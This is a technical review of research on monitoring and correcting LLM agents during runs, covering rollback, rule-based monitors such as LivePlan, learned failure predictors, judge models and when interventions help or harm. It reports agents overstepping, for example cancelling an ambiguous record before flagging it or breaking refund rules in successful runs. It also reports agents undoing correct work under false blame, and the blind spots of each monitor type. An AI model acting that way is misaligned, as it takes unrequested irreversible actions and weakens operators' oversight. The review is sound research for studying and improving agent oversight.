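*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context from the changes the agent has made to the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting off the text, but whether they can reverse a change to the world depends on the action. Reading a file changes nothing, and a renamed file can get its old name back, but some actions are impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. If a bakery's agent has ordered 36 printed bags, deleting the order from its context won't cancel it, and the agent might then order them again.

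Some systems prepare to undo an agent's mistakes before it acts. *Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes a file or writes to a database. Snapshots can't reverse effects outside the system, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. *POLAR* (2026) works out the sequence of recovery steps before anyone approves an action, so that a reviewer can inspect it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had ways to undo external effects such as payments.

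An agent's own warning may come too late. In one test from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents were able to cancel a record even though another record also matched the request. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B cancelled a record, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

Monitors that run between actions can also be slower. A one-second check is far too slow to run on every token of a chatbot's reply, but it adds little delay to a step in which an agent writes a plan, calls a tool and waits for the result.

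### LivePlan's rules for coding agents

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (August 2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues present LivePlan, a monitor for agents that fix bugs reported on GitHub. The agent's instructions give it a plan to follow: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch.

LivePlan keeps two records of each run. The first is a graph whose nodes are the agent's distinct thoughts and actions and whose edges give their order. When the agent repeats an action, the graph gains an edge back to an earlier node, so a loop is easy to detect. The second lists the agent's phases in order, which makes it possible to see skipped phases and long stretches in a single phase.

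Once the agent has proposed a step, LivePlan provisionally adds it to both records and checks ten rules before the step runs. Five of them block the step:

- patching before locating the bug
- finishing without a patch
- submitting without validation
- going round in circles in thought
- going round in circles in action

LivePlan then rejects the step, adds advice to the agent's history and has the agent propose another. The remaining rules cover a single repeated action and long stretches in any of the four phases, with a limit of seven steps. Both can be legitimate, so LivePlan lets the step run and adds advice afterwards.

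Checking the rules takes a few milliseconds and doesn't require a language model. LivePlan calls an advisor only when a rule fires. The advisor is a stronger model that reads the bug report and the recent steps and recommends one next step. Calls to the advisor must be at least five steps apart, and LivePlan uses prewritten advice in between. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for teams of agents, in which a filter decides when to trigger a supervisor without using a language model.

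After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the next step through so that the run can't stall. This is reasonable for a patch in a test repository, but a monitor for bank transfers would have to pass the decision to a person instead.

In one example, an agent built on DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and got stuck writing test scripts. Without LivePlan, it carried on to step 55 and failed. With LivePlan, the rule against prolonged validation fired at step 22, and the advisor suggested that the agent stop testing and inspect the core logic. The agent submitted a correct patch at step 33.

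### What LivePlan gained, and from where

Liu and colleagues used two collections of real GitHub issues, the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 264 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each table cell gives the share of issues solved, then the average cost per issue in dollars.

| Benchmark | Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | No intervention | 21.8%, 0.05 | 13.2%, 0.78 | 52.5%, 0.24 |
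| Pro | New plan after a finished run (SAGE) | 18.8%, 0.23 | 18.2%, 1.16 | 50.4%, 0.34 |
| Pro | Rules with prewritten advice | 25.0%, 0.11 | 18.9%, 0.98 | 54.2%, 0.23 |
| Pro | Advisor every five steps | 28.8%, 0.12 | 26.1%, 0.84 | 54.5%, 0.32 |
| Pro | LivePlan | 34.1%, 0.15 | 28.4%, 1.04 | 58.0%, 0.24 |
| Verified | No intervention | 38.2%, 0.04 | 37.8%, 0.46 | 74.2%, 0.30 |
| Verified | LivePlan | 49.4%, 0.08 | 48.4%, 0.58 | 79.2%, 0.25 |

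LivePlan raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by about 10 percentage points on average, for an extra 8 cents per issue. DeepSeek-V3's cost on Pro tripled, mainly because the agent took 30 steps instead of 16, as LivePlan discouraged it from skipping validation. MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three models, gained the least, so current frontier models might gain even less.

A stronger model also advised the agents, so these gains don't measure monitoring alone. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised its predecessor. The rules with prewritten advice, which use no advisor, gained only 1.7 to 5.8 points. Liu and colleagues consider a stronger advisor necessary for useful advice. They used the same pairings for every method with an advisor, so comparisons between those methods are fair in this respect. But they didn't try an advisor of equal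 strength, or compare LivePlan with giving the stronger model the whole task.

The next table compares each method with the run without intervention. It adds up the results for the three models on Pro, counting only runs in which the method intervened.

| Method | Failures fixed | Successes spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| New plan after a finished run (SAGE) | 63 | 60 |
| Rules with prewritten advice | 68 | 44 |
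| Advisor every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

LivePlan beat the periodic advisor because it derailed fewer runs that would have succeeded, rather than because it rescued more that would have failed. A periodic advisor has to comment whether or not anything is wrong, which gives it more chances to mislead the agent. In one run, the agent had just found the bug at step 10 when the advisor told it to keep exploring. The advisor suggested a patch after step 15, but the agent had already decided to finish.

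SAGE has an advisor read a finished run and write a new plan. The agent then starts again with that plan. One plan referred to a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it and ended without a patch. The advisor isn't told whether the original run succeeded. A reviewer with a reliable test of success could leave successful runs alone and avoid most of the 60 losses, so this comparison is weak evidence about post-execution review in general.

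On Verified, LivePlan fixed 152 failures but turned 26 successes into failures. Liu and colleagues attribute nearly all of LivePlan's regressions to agents that failed to follow correct advice. In their example, MiniMax-M2.5 was still reading code when the rule against prolonged navigation fired at step 14. The advisor correctly listed five changes, but the agent later undid one of them and submitted a partial patch. In the run without the interruption, the agent kept reading until step 24 and solved the issue. The rule therefore seems partly responsible, because it interrupted a search that was going to succeed. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones, so a limit of seven will also interrupt many runs that are going well.

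Chance also explains some of the changes. Liu and colleagues ran the agents on Pro twice without intervention and kept only the issues with the same result both times. On these, LivePlan's gains were 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, compared with 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 on the full set. That is a drop of 35% to 42%, though Liu and colleagues call the two sets of gains comparable. We would expect some of that drop, because the filter removes borderline issues, where a small intervention helps most. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, LivePlan's lead over the periodic advisor shrank to one issue out of 213.

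LivePlan's rule set would be a very poor detector of failing runs. LivePlan called the advisor in 83% of MiniMax-M2.5's runs on Pro, although that model solved over half of the issues without help. The method can tolerate so many false alarms because it usually responds with a suggestion that the agent can ignore.

### Learning what healthy runs look like

Sunny Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, also from August 2026, describes a monitor that learns only from healthy runs, without rules about good practice or examples of failure. After each step, it records a rough numerical fingerprint of the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and facts such as which tool the agent called and whether it returned an error. A small recurrent network trained on the healthy runs predicts these measurements for the next step. The prediction errors feed a cumulative sum,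 which triggers an alarm when it passes a level set from healthy runs. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

Dubey planted faults in nine sets of live agent runs. The monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops and 17% to 100% of cascading tool errors, depending on the set. It caught at most 20% of wrong documents, presumably because an agent given bad information can still behave normally. Adding measurements of the content, such as how well a search result matched the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%.

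The monitor didn't transfer between models. When it was calibrated on agents running Qwen2.5 7B and used on agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools, its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the measurements contained a good signal, but the monitor had been comparing them with the wrong baseline. Refitting takes under two seconds. Most of the work is collecting enough healthy runs under the new conditions, which an operator would have to do after every change of model, tools or sampling temperature.

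The monitor also did badly on failures that nobody had planted. Of 30 runs at a high temperature, 11 failed, and the monitor ranked failed and healthy runs no better than chance. Seven of the 11 stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checks for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven.

### Recomputing the answer and trying again

Dubey also tested two checks for tasks in which an agent looks up figures and reports a total. One recalculates the total from the tool results the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. Neither needs training data or a threshold.

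On the same runs, recalculating the total caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the trained monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms, a rate of 17%. Adding the check for missing calls raised detection to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs on different task instances is a fairer test. On those runs, recalculating the total caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4.6%.

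The check on totals can only run once the agent states a total, so it keeps a wrong answer from reaching the user but doesn't prevent wasted work. A third check runs earlier, as soon as a tool returns a result, and compares the result with the formats the tool can produce. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with planted data corruption, almost always within one step.

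When a check failed, Dubey returned the run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. The table shows how often this corrected the 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just a fresh attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An instruction to check again | 36% |
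| The finding, with values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

Only the 45% result is clearly better than a fresh attempt after allowing for the number of comparisons, and its lead over the two 36% results could be due to chance. Giving the agent the values made no visible difference, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. Across the 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It did not make any correct answers wrong, because the checks had flagged no correct runs.

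This rollback rebuilds only the conversation. That's enough when the tools only look things up, but it wouldn't unsend an email. Retrying also fails when the fault lies outside the agent. In a smaller live test, retries fixed four of five cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but a broken tool returned the same broken result each time. There the benefit came from stopping early, with looping runs ending at step 10 instead of 30.

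*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier state, using a tool that also carries back a lesson about what went wrong. This depends on the agent noticing that its approach isn't working, and the small models in Theron's experiment rarely noticed their own errors.

### Monitors trained to warn early

PrefixGuard, the monitor that Huang and colleagues trained on the outcomes of past runs, needs no labels for individual steps. If a run has $T$ steps, the training target for the prefix that ends at step $t$ is

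$$p_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run fails and } T - t \le H, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the chosen number of steps ahead. A program extracts the action, tool, inputs and result from each step, and a small recurrent network scores the history, so the monitoring uses no language model.

On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, PrefixGuard with a three-step horizon caught 99.7% of failures, with an average of 17% of the run left. With an unlimited horizon, it caught 88% but did so earlier, when an average of 55% of the run was left. The false alarm rates were 12% and 11%, slightly above the 10% target. A much older anomaly detector caught every failure, but with only 8% of the run left, which is often too little time to act.

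With a short horizon, the target depends on when the run ends as well as whether it fails, so PrefixGuard may partly be learning signs that a run is about to stop. This could also explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as a judge without training, did no better than guessing on one benchmark. A judge can recognise that a run will fail without being able to tell that it has three steps left. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so PrefixGuard may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. Huang and colleagues haven't yet tested it on unseen tasks or used its alarms to intervene in live runs.

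A monitor trained on outcomes also learns to accept bad behaviour that leads to success. Huang and colleagues checked 359 online-shopping runs from τ²-Bench against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule, and in five of those the shop's software never rejected the action. But the rules alone would predict failure poorly, since only 19 of the 94 failed runs broke one.

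In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read each prefix of a run by a team of agents and either let the run continue or raise an alarm that names the faulty step and the responsible agent. They first trained it on pairs of prefixes that differ only by the turn containing the decisive error, where the correct verdict is "continue" without that turn and "alarm" with it. Further training rewarded the model for naming a step close to the labelled one.

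This auditor identified the exact step in 59.5% of faulty runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound ones (4 of 169). Nine models without this training had false alarm rates of 43% to 98%. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the right step in 54.0% of faulty runs, so the trained auditor's main advantage was its low false alarm rate. Runs averaged 11.5 turns, so repeated checking probably accounts for many of the other models' false alarms. The trained auditor took about 1 second per check, compared with 26 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

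The auditor's false alarm rate would probably be higher in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its goal, but ordinary successful runs often include such slips. Three of the auditor's four false alarms came while an agent was correcting itself, which is common in messier runs.

The test failures may also have been unusually easy to locate. All the coding failures and most of the mathematics failures were planted, using a short list of fault types. The auditor's F1 for identifying the exact step was 77 to 79 out of 100 in those two areas. On general tasks, where most failures were natural, it scored 49 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 42. On a separate collection of failed runs, the auditor identified the right step 57.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 38.1% of the time. Those percentages are consistent with 15 correct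 out of 26 alarms for the auditor and 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1, so the auditor may have raised fewer alarms without locating more errors.

### Which failures each approach catches

| Approach | Tends to catch | Tends to miss | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Skipped steps, loops, forbidden actions | Wrong content in an orderly run | Someone who knows the procedure |
| Learned scores | Unusual behaviour, patterns that preceded past failures | Wrong facts that leave behaviour unchanged | Past runs from the same setting |
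| Judge models | Changes of goal, visible errors in reasoning | Plausible but corrupted data | A model call for each check |
| Recomputation | Wrong totals, missing tool calls | Errors in tasks with no computable answer | The tool results and a formula |

Dubey compared a learned monitor and a judge on the same runs. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data in the agent's context. The learned monitor caught every case of corrupted data. Using both would therefore catch more failures than either alone, but would also raise more false alarms.

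The approaches also differ in how soon they can act. Dubey's learned monitor needs several unusual steps for its total to trigger an alarm. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the error, and the monitor caught under 5% of failures at a 5% false alarm target. A rule can block a forbidden action the first time the agent proposes it. An operator could therefore run monitors that take little compute at every step and save slower checks, including human approval, for irreversible actions.

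All four approaches can miss a tool result that is wrong but plausible. If a price list shows a bag at 4 dollars when the real price is 6, the agent can follow every rule, behave normally, reason soundly and add up the figures correctly. The monitor would have to check the price against another source to catch the error before the agent places an order.

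## When a correction helps and when it does harm

A correction that rescues failing runs can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a short formula for the net effect and reports an experiment in which corrections usually spoiled more runs than they rescued.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an operator runs an agent twice on the same tasks, once alone and once with a monitor that intervenes. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone but completes with the monitor, and a disruption is the reverse. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes, and $d$ the share of its successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is then

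$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive when $p(r+d) > d$, so intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Their agent, built on Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the tasks without intervention. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so intervening helps only when the failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent's failure rate exceeded this, and the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The intervention helped overall, even though it disrupted more than half of the agent's successes, because the agent rarely succeeded on its own.

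For a hypothetical agent with the same two rates that fails only 43% of its tasks, the formula gives 0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56, a loss of about 27 points.

In practice, the rates vary by task. Qwen-3-8B fails about 43% of HotPotQA questions. In one run of 100 questions, the monitor recovered 7 of 42 failures and disrupted 11 of 58 successes, for a recovery rate $r$ of 17% and a disruption rate $d$ of 19%. The net loss was 4 points, not 27.

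Both rates depend on the monitor as well as the correction. Leaving chance aside, $d$ is the false alarm rate multiplied by the share of falsely flagged runs that then fail. A monitor with fewer false alarms therefore lowers $d$, even if the agent reacts just as badly to each one.

### A critic that made agents worse

The monitor in the main experiment was a critic with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict from each step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When its predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The warning didn't identify the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for four variants in total. The last column gives the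 range across these variants, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Change with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.7 to 0.0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −26.0 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.4 to −30.0 |
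| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 26 points on HotPotQA, so the monitor must have disrupted at least 41% of its successes. One intervention often led to another until the agent ran out of steps, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

The paper's table of recoveries and disruptions doesn't fit these results. It lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would have left the model's success rate almost unchanged. Those counts also don't match the ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery given in the text, so the success rates are better evidence.

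The gains on ALFWorld are small, and the largest, 2.8 points, is close to the smallest the experiment could detect. The pilot results were a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. With the pilot's two rates and the full test's 94% failure rate, the formula gives a predicted gain of about 8 points, but undoing actions gained only 1 to 2.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that a critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to correction. Their critic ranked runs well, but it also raised many false alarms. In the HotPotQA run with 11 disruptions, it intervened three or more times on 78 of the 100 questions, although the agent alone failed 42. The critic must therefore have flagged at least 36 of the 58 questions the agent got right alone, a false alarm rate of 62% or more. That makes the experiment a poor test of what a monitor with few false alarms could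 do.

A stricter threshold didn't fix that. With thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, Qwen-3-8B scored between 43% and 54% on HotPotQA, always below the 57% it scored on its own. The scores varied too irregularly to show a trend.

### Early interventions and random ones

Qwen-3-8B scored 51% on HotPotQA when the critic decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions came equally often but at random moments. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from interrupting the model at all. The comparison may understate how well the critic works, because the model with the critic averaged 54.7% over the three runs of the main experiment.

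In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps if left alone. For example, when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed. This finding might partly reflect the benchmark, since an agent that answers most easy questions at once has few longer successful runs that an intervention could disrupt.

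Allowing interventions only after step 5 raised the HotPotQA score to 53%, still below the unaided agent's score. On ALFWorld, the same rule eliminated the gain. Success was 4.3% when the system undid actions and 5.8% when it added warnings, compared with 5.8% with no monitor. A delay avoids disrupting runs that would succeed quickly, but it also prevents the monitor from redirecting runs that go wrong early.

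### What perfect timing could achieve

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated what would happen on HotPotQA if the system undid actions only in runs that were going to fail. They compared this with running the agent twice and always choosing the better run.

| Agent | Alone | Perfect intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
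| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect intervention gains only 4 to 8 points because this correction fixes few failures even when it is well timed. A more informative correction could raise that maximum gain. Choosing between two runs gains 7 to 11 points, but only with a complete second run and a perfect judge. On questions that only one of two runs had answered correctly, the critic picked the correct run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.

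The last column also shows how much of $r$ and $d$ is chance. If a second unaided run can raise Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 68%, it must succeed on about 11 questions in 100 that the first run failed. On average, it will also fail about as many that the first run solved. Two runs with no monitor would therefore show about 11 recoveries and 11 disruptions, compared with 7 and 11 in the monitored run. Chance changes cancel out in the net result but inflate both rates. The 56% disruption rate on ALFWorld may also be largely chance, since an agent that succeeds 11% of the time may not repeat a success.

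### Doubt from the model and doubt from outside

In the four small models Theron tested, stated confidence was a poor trigger for corrections, though it would be the easiest to use. It still averaged over 95% at the first error, and among steps at the same position in a solution, it separated wrong steps from sound ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56. Counting steps did better, at 0.69 to 0.74, because later steps are more likely to come after an error. Stated confidence might work better in larger models trained to reason at length, but Theron didn't test any.

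These models did respond to doubt when someone else supplied it. Theron cut off faulty solutions just after the first error and sound solutions at similar points, replaced the stated confidence with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He used two prompts, one with no advice about low confidence and one with an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if confidence was below 50%. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

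| Model | Prompt | After an error: 95% → 10% | After sound steps: 95% → 10% | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No advice | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| | Re-examine | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No advice | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| | Re-examine | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | No advice | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
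| | Re-examine | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | No advice | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |
| | Re-examine | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

The last column is the share of alarms that must be correct for the injected doubt to help overall. If $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ is the gain after an error and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss after sound steps, it equals

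$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For Llama with the instruction to re-examine, the break-even precision is 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. The calculation is the same as before, except that it covers only flagged solutions, so the monitor's precision replaces the failure rate. A monitor with 56% precision, like the classifier that Sun and colleagues used to decide when to intervene, would help Qwen and Phi-4, roughly break even on Llama and harm Mistral.

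Some of these thresholds are probably too low because they are based on the gain over a stated confidence of 95%, which made some models less likely to fix an error than leaving them alone. Mistral corrected 6.6% of errors without interference under the plain prompt, and compared with that, doubt added 1.8 points instead of 3.7. If the 95% tag makes no difference on sound steps, where the models usually state about 95% confidence anyway, Mistral's threshold rises from 67% to 81% and Llama's from 56% to 64%. The lowest threshold, 20.5% for Phi-4, is based on only 25 faulty and 18 sound solutions, and the drop on the sound ones could be due to chance.

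The formula also assumes a single alarm at exactly the right step, so it omits the false alarms that build up over repeated checks. For a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, Theron adds a loss of 22.6 points for false alarms before an error at step 6. That figure is the chance of at least one false alarm in the first five steps, but most models recover from most false alarms. Llama loses 22.8 points per false alarm, so its expected loss would be nearer 5 points.

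Telling the models which step contained an error usually didn't lead them to the right answer. When Theron added a sentence saying that the step was wrong, three of the models reached the right answer in 34% to 43% of cases, and Mistral did in about 14%.

### Corrections with a diagnosis

In both experiments, the warnings contained little or no information about the mistake. Vasudev and colleagues also tried longer feedback, but the agent's own model wrote it. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the longer feedback raised the score to 54.0%, from 49.7% with the shorter warnings. For MiniMax-M2.1, it lowered the score from 36.7% to 24.7%.

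Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, got much better results by checking for a specific failure first. Their system looks at the agent's last five steps for problems such as repeated actions or claims the evidence doesn't support. It then gives the agent a diagnosis and lessons from similar failures it has fixed before. At 200 points where the system wanted to intervene, the researchers continued the run from the same state with and without the guidance. The final score was better with guidance in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

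A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, served as both agent and monitor, so a stronger adviser isn't essential. But the system did have to check whether the agent needed help before intervening. On an online-shopping benchmark, the agent scored 0.170 alone, 0.468 with the full system, and 0.136 when the system intervened without this check. The agent also usually did badly on these tasks, which is where the formula predicts the most benefit.

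LivePlan, which combined specific advice with a stronger adviser, also fixed far more runs than it spoiled. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) found that switching to a stronger model rescued the most runs for every type of failure, but the paper notes that this replaces the agent instead of repairing it.

### Handing over to a stronger model

Replacing the agent partway through can work even when the monitor's signal is weak. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh et al., 2026), small open models operate a computer and hand difficult tasks over to Claude Opus 5. The monitor compares the small model's activations with those from that model's past successes and failures. During a run, this signal had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.61 on the two models for which the paper reports it.

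Success still rose from 37% to 74% for the agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 64% of tasks handed over to Opus. Handing over the same share at random gave 62%. Across four small models, the full system beat random handover by 6.6 to 11.9 points. For the Qwen3.5 agent, success was 68% without a separate feature in which the small model monitors Opus after the handover and can make it reconsider, so about half of the lead may come from that feature.

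Handing over to Opus helped even when the triggers were random, because Opus was so much better at the tasks. The critic, by contrast, ranked runs well but triggered an uninformative correction and did harm. Opus alone succeeded 73% of the time, so the advantage of handing over to it partway, rather than using it throughout, is mainly that it saves money, at 41 cents per task instead of 51. An operator whose agent already runs on the strongest available model can only hand over to a person.

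### Errors that need no help

A monitor may not need to intervene even when it correctly detects an error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in recorded runs of web and computer-use agents, 725 of which the agents fixed unaided. Half of the recoveries with a clear start and end took at most two steps on computer tasks, or three on web tasks. On computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46%, so stronger agents may need less help from a monitor.

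A monitor could therefore wait a step or two before responding to a reversible error. Duan and colleagues ran no interventions, so their results don't show how much waiting would help. Waiting is no use if the next action can't be undone, such as a payment.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tried to predict whether an intervention would help, rather than whether something was wrong. They gave outdated information to an agent built on Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, then ran two branches from the same state. In one, the agent continued as normal, and in the other, it looked at its surroundings again. The model always chose its most likely next token, which removes most of the chance variation between branches. In 106 tasks with outdated information, looking again turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. With correct information, it turned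 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, so even an action that looks harmless can make an agent fail.

They then trained a small program to estimate the chance of success with and without the second look. On 75 new tasks with the same kind of outdated information, it rescued 9 of 30 failures and spoiled 2 of 45 successes. The recovery rate of 30% and disruption rate of 4% put the threshold at 13%, far below the 82% in the ALFWorld pilot. Over all 300 test runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, and the program never intervened when the information was correct. An ordinary fault detector that intervened about as often gained 2 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Three quarters of the test runs contained a planted fault, a larger share than most operators would see.

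### Larger models and misplaced doubt

Size alone doesn't protect an agent from harmful criticism. The critic harmed MiniMax-M2.1 far more than Qwen-3-8B, although MiniMax-M2.1 is far larger. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues falsely blamed agents for problems after the agents had finished a task correctly. Fourteen recent models then damaged their correct work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

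These accusations were harsher than a monitor's warning. Many came from a supposed superior, and the agents could not check the facts that would have settled the matter. But the same remedy could work for monitors. In tests with two of the models, requiring agents to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the damage rate from 42% to 13%. A monitor that quotes the faulty line or the conflicting tool result would give an agent something to check.

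### A pilot test before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot on 50 to 100 tasks, comparing the agent with and without the intervention. The other experiments suggest a few additions:

1. Choose tasks that match real use, including the proportion the agent already handles well, because a test set full of failures will flatter the monitor.
2. Where the environment can be reset, branch each run at the first alarm and continue it both with and without the correction. Otherwise, run the agent alone twice to see how often its results change by chance.
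3. Count recoveries and disruptions separately, and record how many alarms came on runs that would have succeeded.
4. Add a comparison with alarms at random moments, to test the timing, and one with a neutral message, to test the content. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses such a placebo to separate the information in a message from the effect of interrupting.

$p$ exceeds the threshold $d/(r+d)$ exactly when there are more recoveries than disruptions, so the two counts can be compared without calculating the threshold. The difference between them must be larger than chance would be likely to produce. With 10 recoveries and 4 disruptions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the intervention had no effect. With 12 and 3, it would occur about 4% of the time. Fifty tasks are therefore enough to detect a severe loss like MiniMax-M2.1's but not to confirm a gain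 of 2 or 3 points.

The count also gives a spoiled success and a missed rescue equal weight. SOMA's calibration counts only the right answers that an intervention spoils. As a middle course, an operator can multiply $d$ by a weight before calculating the threshold. If a spoiled success counts double, the threshold in the ALFWorld pilot rises from 82% to 90%, and the 89% failure rate no longer justifies intervening.

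If the intervention fails the pilot, the operator can keep the monitor and change the response to an alarm, such as by adding a diagnosis or sending the run to a stronger model. Each new version, agent or kind of task needs its own pilot. Vasudev and colleagues consider it unreliable to apply results from question answering to coding, because their estimates varied so much between models and benchmarks.

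## Monitoring during the run compared with review afterwards

An operator can also leave the agent alone until it finishes, judge the complete record, and then accept the result, try again with a new plan or choose the better of two attempts. This gives up any chance of preventing harm, so it's only worthwhile if the later judgement is better. Later judgement is usually better in the direct comparisons, but the gap ranges from slight to very large, and part of it comes from how researchers set up the tests.

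### Why a finished run is easier to judge

A reviewer knows the outcome. In the bakery problem, anyone who knows that the profit is 70 dollars can reject an answer of 94 without reading the working. For a coding agent, the reviewer can run tests on the final patch.

The reviewer also sees what came after each step. Later text may expose an error by contradicting an earlier claim, or prevent a false alarm by showing that the model dropped a bad idea. The reviewer makes one decision per run, so false alarms don't build up over dozens of checks. Finally, the reviewer has time to run code, compare the record with server logs or ask an expert, while an online monitor must keep pace or make the run wait.

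A better online monitor could overcome some of these disadvantages:

| Reviewer's advantage | What an online monitor can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Calibrate its threshold on whole runs | Some detection, because the threshold must be stricter |
| More time | Pause the run before irreversible actions | Slow checks on every step |
| Later context | Wait a few steps after a reversible action, and revise earlier verdicts | Anything that happens after an irreversible action |
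| The outcome | Forecast it, or try the action on a copy of the environment | The real outcome |

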